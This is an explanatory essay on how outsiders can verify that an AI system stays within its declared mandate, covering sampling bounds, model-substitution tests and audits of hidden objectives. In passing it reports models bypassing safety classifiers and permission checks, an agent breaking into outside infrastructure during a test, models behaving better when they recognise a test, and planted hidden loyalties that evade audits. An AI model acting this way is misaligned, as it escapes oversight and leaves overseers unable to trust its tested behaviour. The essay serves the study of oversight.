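# Verifying that an influential AI system stays within its declared mandate

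## What a declared mandate is and what it takes to check one

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort benefit claims, rank posts, screen messages and advise people about health, money and law. Many publish an account of what the system is for, for example in a government register or product documentation. The account usually lists what the system does, for whom and with what data. It may also set limits, for example that the system does not decide claims, sell data or report anyone to the police.

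A *declared mandate* is a public statement of what an AI system does, together with the claim that it does nothing else. That second part is the *scope claim*. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system and makes the claims about it. An *affected person* is anyone affected by the system's outputs or decisions, whether or not they use it or agreed to it. The *verifier* is whoever checks the operator's claims, and may be an affected person, a researcher, an auditor or a regulator.

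*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from 30 institutions, introduced the AI field to the question of how outsiders could check such statements, in roughly its present form. Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which people can bring evidence and arguments, and surveyed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms for supplying that evidence. They argued that people whom AI may affect deserve to be able to scrutinise developers' claims, and acknowledged that many were too vague to assess.

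### Some published mandates

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry responsible for benefits, published a compact mandate on 30 October 2025. *Urgent Journal Messages* is DWP's public record of a tool that reads the around 2 million messages a month that people on Universal Credit, a state benefit, send to their case managers through an online journal. The tool searches each message for specific words and phrases, multiplies the hits by weights and calculates a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a set threshold, the tool adds a flag, which the case manager sees in red. It uses only the text of the message and produces only the flag. Case managers still review every message, flagged or not, and decide what to do.

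DWP also reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) explains that this means about 15 of every 100 flags are right, and the tool catches about four-fifths of the messages that should be flagged.

All of this concerns the positive half of the mandate, and the entry has little on the negative half. DWP describes the tool as an aid to prioritisation rather than decision making, and limits access to the data to Universal Credit data scientists and "other analysts using Universal Credit data". Under "data sharing agreements" it enters "N/A". Nothing in the entry suggests that DWP passes journal messages to fraud investigators, but the entry doesn't mention them, so a claimant who worries about this has no written commitment to hold the department to. The "N/A" doesn't settle the matter, since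 a department may not need a formal agreement to move data between its own teams.

Four weeks later the department published a mandate with much more explicit limits. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers two tools that read about 25,000 scanned letters a day, label them by theme and list people who may need urgent help. According to DWP, the system does not make or influence decisions about entitlement, the software removes personal data before the analysis, and the platform has no connection to the internet. Under "appeals and review" DWP enters "N/A" because, it says, the output does not affect anyone's award. If this claim about the system's scope were wrong, a mistake in the paperwork would leave people with no route of appeal.

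Even these explicit limits leave room for interpretation. The daily list contains no personal data, but each letter on it has an ID that staff can use to find the customer's record in a separate system, so leaving personal data off the list does not limit what staff can find out from it. Staff also pass labels, such as "change of address", to the team that handles the benefit in question. Whether that counts as influencing a decision depends on what "influence" covers, which DWP does not define.

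A company's mandate can be far broader. The *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how the company's models should behave. Under the heading "No other objectives", the October 2025 version forbids the models to pursue any goal that does not follow from the instructions that apply to them. Examples of forbidden goals include earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, and enforcing laws or morality. Directly below, OpenAI adds that it runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies and, after human review, may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

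The prohibition and the monitoring are compatible because the prohibition applies to the model, which reports nobody, while the company around it sometimes may. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the model, which the Spec covers, from the product, which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement, memory and other layers. Users can easily misread a claim about the model's scope as a claim about the scope of the whole service.

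Mandates also change, so anyone who checks a system against its mandate has to know which version was in force. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "red-line principles", OpenAI's highest-level commitments, were unchanged. But OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can.

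### Why the scope claim is the hard half

Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI that reads 100,000 claimants' messages a month. In its declared mandate, the office states that the AI sorts messages by urgency, flags threats of violence, and passes nothing to fraud investigators. A claimant needs an emergency payment, and to explain why, she would have to mention that her brother has been sleeping on her sofa. She mentions it if she believes the statement about fraud investigators, but if she doesn't, she may leave it out or not write at all. That would be a *chilling effect*, in which people refrain from lawful conduct because they fear being watched or penalised.

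The positive half of this mandate is fairly easy to test. Someone can write to the office about an eviction due tomorrow and see whether a case manager rings back ahead of the usual queue. A few such observations are decent evidence that the system sorts by urgency. A single message forwarded to fraud investigators would refute the promise not to forward them, so that promise is a verifiable claim in the sense that Brundage and colleagues gave the term. But no finite number of messages that weren't forwarded can prove it.

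Suppose the system forwards 100 of the month's 100,000 messages. A verifier picks *n* messages at random and traces each one to every place where a copy ends up. Her chance of missing all 100 is about (1 − *n*/100,000)^100, which is 37% if she traces 1,000 messages and 5% if she traces 3,000. If the system forwards only one message a month, she must trace 95,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Tracing all 100,000 would settle the matter only for that month.

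This calculation overstates what the verifier can detect. It assumes that she can follow every copy, but a claimant or an outside researcher sees only what the office sends back. It also assumes that the messages she traces have a fair chance of including the ones that matter. If she writes her own test messages instead, and the system forwards only those that mention a lodger or an unregistered job, she can send thousands about evictions without any being forwarded.

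Ordinary error also makes a mandate harder to check. With a precision like that of DWP's journal tool, about 85 of every 100 flags would be mistakes. A claimant who learned that her harmless message was flagged for violence could conclude very little, because either an inaccurate tool or one with an undeclared purpose could have flagged it.

Examining how the system is built, instead of counting what it does, partly avoids these problems. For example, DWP states that its letter-scanning platform has no connection to the internet. If this is true, the platform cannot send letters out over the internet on any day or for any input, and nobody has to watch for it. But this covers only the internet channel. Staff still receive the daily list, and someone whose findings others trust still has to inspect the platform's connections.

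### What a check has to establish

Every means of checking a mandate has to answer three questions:

1. Is the system under examination the one in use?
2. Does that system do only what the operator has declared?
3. Why should the affected person believe whoever checked?

A check can do well on one of these and fail completely on another. For example, an auditor may carefully examine a copy of the benefits office's system on Monday, and the office may change the live system on Tuesday.

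What counts as "the same system" depends on its parts, which include the model weights, the system prompt and the surrounding software. The *model weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. DWP's journal tool attaches its weights to words and phrases, so a person with access and enough time could read through the list. The letter scanner's model has about 406 million weights, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them. The *system prompt* is text that the operator puts in front of a user's message to instruct the model, for example to sort messages by urgency. Users rarely see it. In the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that even developers who build products on its models may not know that a system message exists. The surrounding software is ordinary code that fetches the messages and delivers the results.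 The benefits office could add one line of code there to copy messages to the fraud team, without changing the weights or the system prompt.

The usual way to check that two files are identical is to compare their *hashes*. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound procedure, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. So if an auditor publishes the hash of the files she examined, and the files at the office later give the same hash, they are the same files. A hash of the weights alone would not reveal a new system prompt, though, and even a hash of all the files doesn't show whether the machine that handles the messages is running them.

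Checking that a system does only what is declared raises the scope problem again, and some commitments are harder still to check because they concern what the operator intends. OpenAI says that some of its own commitments are of this kind and go beyond directly measurable model behaviour, including its pledge never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A verifier could find a slanted system message, but it would be much harder to show that the slant was deliberate, or that no such message has ever existed.

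The remaining question is whether a benefits claimant has reason to believe the result of a check. She might well ask this first, though technical people tend to leave it until last. She won't read the model's weights herself, so she has to rely on someone else, who may depend on the operator for money or access. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, raises this objection to a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies, because the measuring would then happen inside the institutions being measured. Taylor contrasts this with mathematics, where an OpenAI model solved ten open problems and produced machine-checkable proofs that anyone could download and verify in minutes, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word for them. Checks on a benefits office seldom come close to that level of independent verification.

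To use a *digital signature*, the signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of a document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If the auditor signs her report, the office cannot edit it afterwards without being detected, and she will find it hard to deny signing it. The signature is not evidence that the report is true.

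### Who can break a mandate

The most obvious breach is one by the operator. A manager at the benefits office might add a line to the system prompt asking the model to mark messages that hint at undeclared income. Or she might leave the AI unchanged and give the fraud team a login to the message archive. Both expose the claimant equally, but examining the model and its prompt could reveal only the added line. To detect the fraud team's access, a verifier needs records of who opened which messages.

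A government can also compel a breach. Suppose a court orders the office to hand over every message that mentions certain names, and forbids it to disclose the order. Even if the office meant its mandate sincerely, its public statement is now false and it may not be free to correct it, so the good character of the people in charge no longer protects the claimant. Some operators write an exception for this into the mandate. In its Model Spec, OpenAI rules out letting localisation override the more important principles in its consumer products, "except as it relates to legal compliance", but commits to being transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws. A change that a government compels may then comply with the mandate's wording and still surprise the person affected.

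Finally, a model can depart from the mandate without being told to. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it never covers every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. At the benefits office, a model trained on old case files might learn that staff used to answer quickly when a message hinted at a lodger, and start ranking such messages as urgent. The message about the claimant's brother would then move to the top of a case manager's screen, although nobody chose that. A more serious possibility is a *hidden objective*, a goal that a model pursues under some conditions and does not disclose.

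An operator can learn of a breach of this sort later than the victim does. Taylor describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a system using OpenAI's models, during a test of its hacking abilities, found a security loophole and got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, and OpenAI realised five days later that its own test was the cause. During those five days, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly reported that its test had stayed within bounds.

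Different checks suit different breaches. Outside testing and audit access are the main ways to catch a model that departs from its mandate. Tamper-evident logs and attestation are more useful for checking what the operator ran and who accessed the data. A warrant canary, a regularly renewed statement that no secret order has arrived, addresses only compelled breaches. Independent evaluation and transparency reports could in principle cover any of these three kinds of breach, but how much they cover depends on what the operator shows the evaluator or publishes.

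## Testing a system from outside

Anyone who can use a system can test it without asking the operator. Such a tester has *black-box access*, which means she can choose the inputs and see the outputs but can't look at the model, the code or the records. She can still learn a lot this way about a chatbot or a video feed. A claimant at the benefits office sees much less, perhaps a reply, a phone call or, months later, a letter from a fraud investigator.

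### Ways to collect evidence

Researchers who study social media often use *test accounts*, or "sock puppets", which are automated accounts that imitate users. The researcher decides what each account watches, searches for and follows. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) explains that this lets researchers observe what a user would see while controlling for other variables.

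A *paired test* applies the same idea to single inputs. The tester sends two messages that differ in one feature and compares the results. At the benefits office, both messages would ask for an emergency payment, but only one would mention a brother sleeping on the sofa. One pair proves little, because staff and software vary from day to day. Suppose 2% of ordinary claimants hear from fraud investigators within three months, and mentioning the brother doubles this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,100 messages of each kind. She would have to invent more than 2,000 claimants, and making false benefit claims is a crime. Test accounts and paired inputs therefore work much better for feeds and chatbots, which anyone can join, than for a benefits office.

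In a *data donation*, many real users instead give researchers copies of what they sent to a system and what it returned, for example by installing a browser extension or exporting their account history. These records can include inputs that researchers would not have thought to write. However, donors select themselves, and a claimant who is hiding a lodger probably won't give her messages to a stranger, even though messages like hers matter most here.

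People can also ask the operator directly. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and to know who has received it. British law has an equivalent. The organisation normally has a month to answer. This is the most relevant method for the claimant because she can ask where her message went. But the answer comes from the office she is trying to check, which may be able to withhold information that would hamper a criminal investigation. A fraud team within the same organisation also may not count as a recipient.

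### Auditing a feed with invented users

Researchers often use test accounts to study *recommender systems*, which choose the posts or videos a person sees. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 TikTok accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25, and assigned each a political leaning. They trained the accounts on left-wing and right-wing channels, with each side represented by an election candidate, two cable news outlets, an independent outlet and an influencer. Before measuring anything else, they collected about 60 recommended videos per account to check that TikTok's recommendations reflected the account's leaning.

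That check matters because a test account that finds nothing may have given the system too little information to respond to. This happened in the pilot, where the accounts only watched partisan videos and their recommendations did not become meaningfully political. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have wrongly concluded that TikTok doesn't personalise by politics.

Testing a claim about what data a system uses calls for a different design. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tests whether the news people read on other sites affects their YouTube recommendations. The study used six groups of test accounts with fresh browser profiles. Four groups visited news articles from the extreme left, left, right or extreme right, one visited misinformation, and one visited no news. All six groups then opened the YouTube homepage, and the study recorded their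 recommendations, once a day for five days. The groups differed only in what they read elsewhere, so a consistent difference between their recommendations would be evidence that YouTube's system had used that reading.

Designs like this depend on keeping everything else equal. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts on machines inside the country and set the language to Kyrgyz. It used each account only once, so that one run could not affect the next.

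*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an outside audit of Twitter by Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), who set up accounts to imitate users from different communities. They found that the algorithmic feed increased these accounts' exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced their exposure to bipartisan sources.

Researchers can also use test accounts to check data that an operator supplies. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces return. About 9.7% of the TikTok account's feed was political, against about 41% of the Instagram account's. These figures are weak evidence about the platforms themselves, because there was only one account on each, and the TikTok account followed German politics in early 2025 while the Instagram account followed American politics in the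 months before the 2024 election.

All of these audits test for a tendency across many recommendations, so a modest number of accounts can be enough. A claim that a system stays within its mandate is harder to verify, because a single exception disproves it.

### How much a clean result proves

The earlier calculation for the benefits office works for any breach rate. If a system breaches its mandate on a fraction *p* of inputs, a tester who draws *n* inputs independently and at random has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing no breach. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives what statisticians call the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

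For the benefits office, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.1%, which leaves room for 100 forwarded messages a month.

The bound is less reassuring when a breach has a rare trigger. Suppose the system forwards only messages that contain a certain combination of facts, and 1 message in 10,000 contains it. The chance that 3,000 random tests include no such message is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. The tester would usually report a clean result, but the office would still forward about ten messages a month.

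| Clean random tests | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Messages a month this leaves room for | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 5% |

Breach rates this low occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a somewhat higher rate for a different kind of behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor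 flagged 34 actions (0.063%) that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as extracting a password-like credential without permission. Someone who tried 3,000 such tasks would have about a 15% chance of seeing no flagged actions. An outsider can't monitor the very large numbers of runs that allow OpenAI and Anthropic to find these cases.

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can do much better than random sampling. If she sends 300 messages that all mention a lodger and the office forwards none, she can put an upper bound of 1% on the forwarding rate for lodger messages. A random sample of 3,000 might contain hardly any such messages. But she has to think of lodgers first, and her result doesn't cover unregistered jobs or undeclared savings. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits missed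 a narrow hidden loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, and that detection remained low even then.

The bound doesn't apply to a claimant, because she can't see whether the office forwards her messages. It is most useful where the breach would be in the output itself, for example if a chatbot's declared mandate forbids favouring its owner's products.

### Which model is answering

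Test results apply only to the model that produced them. Many services buy access to another company's model through an *API*, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's answer. The seller could replace that model with a cheaper one without telling anyone. If the benefits office bought its message sorter this way, even the office might not know about the change.

Users sometimes improvise a check. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes users of Claude Opus 5.5 who suspected that Anthropic's app was sometimes passing them to an unreleased model. They asked where the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had gone in May 2026 and told the model not to search. Through the API, Opus 5.5's answers covered his moves only up to July 2024. In the app, some users got the right answer, that he had joined Anthropic. This test is quick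 and free, but it can mislead, because Opus 5.5's stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and it should therefore have answered correctly through the API too.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for whether an API is running the same model as a reference copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. She then compares the answers position by position and counts how often they have the same word or word fragment. If answers from the same source match each other noticeably more than they match answers from the other source, the two sources are probably running different models or different versions of one model.

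In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, and set the test to raise false alarms 5% of the time. It had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as *quantisation*, in which a provider stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. It detected a swap to a different model almost every time, except between members of the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. A watermark or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers, so these differences don't prove that the providers were cheating.

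A seller can defeat this test by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a cheaper model answered just 20% of requests. Even without this trick, the test detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is roughly the false alarm rate. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because the software that runs the model affects the answers. The test can therefore flag honest providers too.

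A later test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), instead ranks each API answer among the answers that the claimed model gives to the same prompt. If the API is running the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Across pairs drawn from five open models, this test detected complete replacement more reliably than the measure used in model equality testing.

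Partial substitution needed another approach, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October as *API-TAIL* (2026). It depends on a difference between honest variation and cheating. Honest providers choose different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and each setting shifts all the answers together. A substitute model adds individual answers that remain improbable under the claimed model whatever the temperature. The test has three steps:

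1. The tester gives each answer a score, *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*². For each word or word fragment, *s* is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model assigns to it), and *H* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the surprisal under that model.
2. She finds the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero.
3. She counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

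TokenRhythm tried this on 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. It also simulated sellers who answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these sellers in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and settings, and the median was 99%. Both older tests caught none under the same calibration, but TokenRhythm had adapted them itself and ran that comparison mainly on very short answers.

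The test failed on the substitutes that most resembled the real model. One was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. In a setting that imitated ordinary use, the test never caught it at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. A seller who replaces a model with its immediate predecessor may therefore be fairly safe from detection. An operator could also make this substitution by accident.

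API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so testers can't use it on closed models like GPT or Claude. For these, they can only compare an API with the developer's official one. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and examined three in depth.

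Zhang and colleagues used *fingerprinting*, in which the tester sends chosen questions and matches the answers against the known response patterns of different models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed, and another 3 were noticeably far from the official model. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence of which model is running rather than proof, and they don't infer that the seller meant to deceive.

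The auditors also avoided contacting the sellers during the audit, because sellers who knew about it might have changed what they served. Even without a warning, an endpoint that passes one week may run something else the next. Testers have to keep repeating these tests or rely on attestation, where the hardware signs a statement of what it is running.

These tests don't help the claimant much, because she sees too little of the model's output to compare it with anything. But the benefits office could run them on its supplier's model and publish the results.

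### Systems that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a system treats a test like any other input. This holds for a simple word-matching tool like DWP's, which cannot tell a test message from a real one. The assumption is much less safe for a large language model, which may be able to tell that someone is testing it, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability may behave better during an audit than afterwards.

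In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several releases old.

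Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so they regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for unprompted recognition in GPT-6 Astra by reading its written reasoning in six test environments. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

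A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed evaluation awareness far more often than earlier models, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. This may not hold for its later models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's investigators had looked at the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the behaviour changed or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for it.

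One small experiment measured the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment, but a fivefold drop is hard to dismiss as noise.

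Testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and still did so in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so the test could overstate what it would do to a real target, though the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced it.

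All this weakens the 3/*n* bound. Suppose the benefits office's model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests can reveal a breach, so the bound rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). With Apollo's figure of 50.6%, 3,000 clean tests count as about 1,480, and the upper limit on forwarded messages rises from 100 a month to 200. If the model instead recognised every test and reduced its breaches by the same factor as Fable 5.2 reduced its cheating, the limit would be nearly 500. If it recognised every test and always behaved perfectly, even a million test messages would tell the tester nothing about ordinary use.

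Nobody outside the office would know which of these cases applied. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for *r*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The tests a model recognises may also be the ones that matter most, since a message written to contain a suspicious detail can easily look contrived.

More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness, a system's suspicion that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, which started from real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, far less than in Apollo's environments. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the figure was 0.76%. This is a good argument for data donation, because donated records come from ordinary use, where the system had little reason to suspect a test. In some models, researchers have also suppressed the internal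 signals that correspond to suspecting a test, to see whether behaviour changes. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need such access in any case, because a model's behaviour varies with its setting and external testing cannot capture every possible output.

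## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor can see more than an outside tester, but only what the operator or the law allows. Researchers disagree about how much access she needs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, so auditors should also see the model's internals and how the operator built and uses the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum and would add more only where a particular audit needs it. They accept that black-box audits have blind spots, so the two papers differ mainly about where an audit should start.

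### Six kinds of access

An auditor needs the system's outputs because nothing else is direct evidence about the model in question. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data, or the same training procedure, can produce many models that behave differently. Suppose the benefits office gives an auditor a login to its message sorter. She can send a message about a brother on the sofa and read its label, which a claimant can't see. If the label is "possible fraud", the sorter does something the office hasn't declared. But the label doesn't show what other software does with the message later, so no number of correct labels can confirm that nothing reaches the fraud team. Outputs also don't reveal anyone's intentions. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study the model separately from the filters around it.

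An auditor with access to a model's internals can see its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes for each input (*activations*), and can usually retrain it slightly. She can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden output, so she depends less on guessing the trigger. She can also look for evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether a user has identified as conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

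An auditor could run the same test for lodgers on the benefits office's model, but the result would probably be inconclusive, because a model that reads messages well enough to sort them is likely to register that one mentions a brother sleeping on the sofa, even if it doesn't use that fact. The auditor also can't learn from the model's internals or outputs what the surrounding software does with the message.

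Training data can show that somebody tried to plant a behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to be secretly loyal to a politician, and black-box audits missed the loyalty. They also had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the training data was planted, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were planted ones. When about 3% was planted, 1 of the 3 top-rated conversations was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to craft training data that looks innocent. The auditor also has to trust that the operator gave her all the data. Even clean data can't confirm a claim about the system's scope, because the model's behaviour also depends on the rest of its training.

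The training procedure includes the *objective function*, the formula that defines what the developer rewards. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's ranking formula, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the formula would have seen the weight immediately, but not its effects. Access to the objective function helps auditors check claims about a system's purpose. If a company declares that its chatbot doesn't pursue revenue, a training reward for purchases would contradict that claim. Finding no such reward would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, because models can learn goals that the developer didn't specify.

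Many scope claims are about where data goes. To check them, an auditor needs deployment records, such as access logs, system prompts and the code that connects the model to other systems. One log entry showing that a fraud investigator opened the message archive would refute the office's promise. A log with no such entry supports the promise only if it is complete and unaltered. The terms of an audit may exclude these records. New York City's law on hiring software requires a bias audit, but Cen and Alur found that the rules don't settle whether the audit covers the software alone or the employer's whole decision process.

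Finally, staff and internal documents are the main evidence of what an operator intended. They can also reveal informal arrangements, such as a manager emailing a list of names to the fraud team every Friday. Auditors depend heavily on the operator's cooperation for this access. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from their report. Such an investigation may answer its seven questions well, but it can't establish that nothing else happened.

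### How often auditors find what is hidden

In 2025 Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested the value of access with a blind experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores in training by unintended means, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three teams, whose access included the weights and the training data, succeeded. The fourth could use the model only through an API and failed. Asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. This is good evidence that access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but it comes from one model and four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

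Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

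| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

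The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment. The agent's poor use of its tools partly explains this. In two thirds of the runs where it had plain text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Evidence from internals was often noisy, and the agent followed false leads as a result. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. The best tools also require the auditor to control the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

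Success also depended on how the developer hid the behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues implanted it with example conversations and used the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and most of the added tools gave worse results than using no added tools.

How much a clean audit should reassure someone depends on how often the audit catches hidden behaviours. Suppose an affected person thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch 58% of such behaviours and finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%, so her opinion should barely change. Real audits may do better or worse, since Sheshadri and colleagues' models all had planted behaviours, which real hidden behaviours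 may not resemble.

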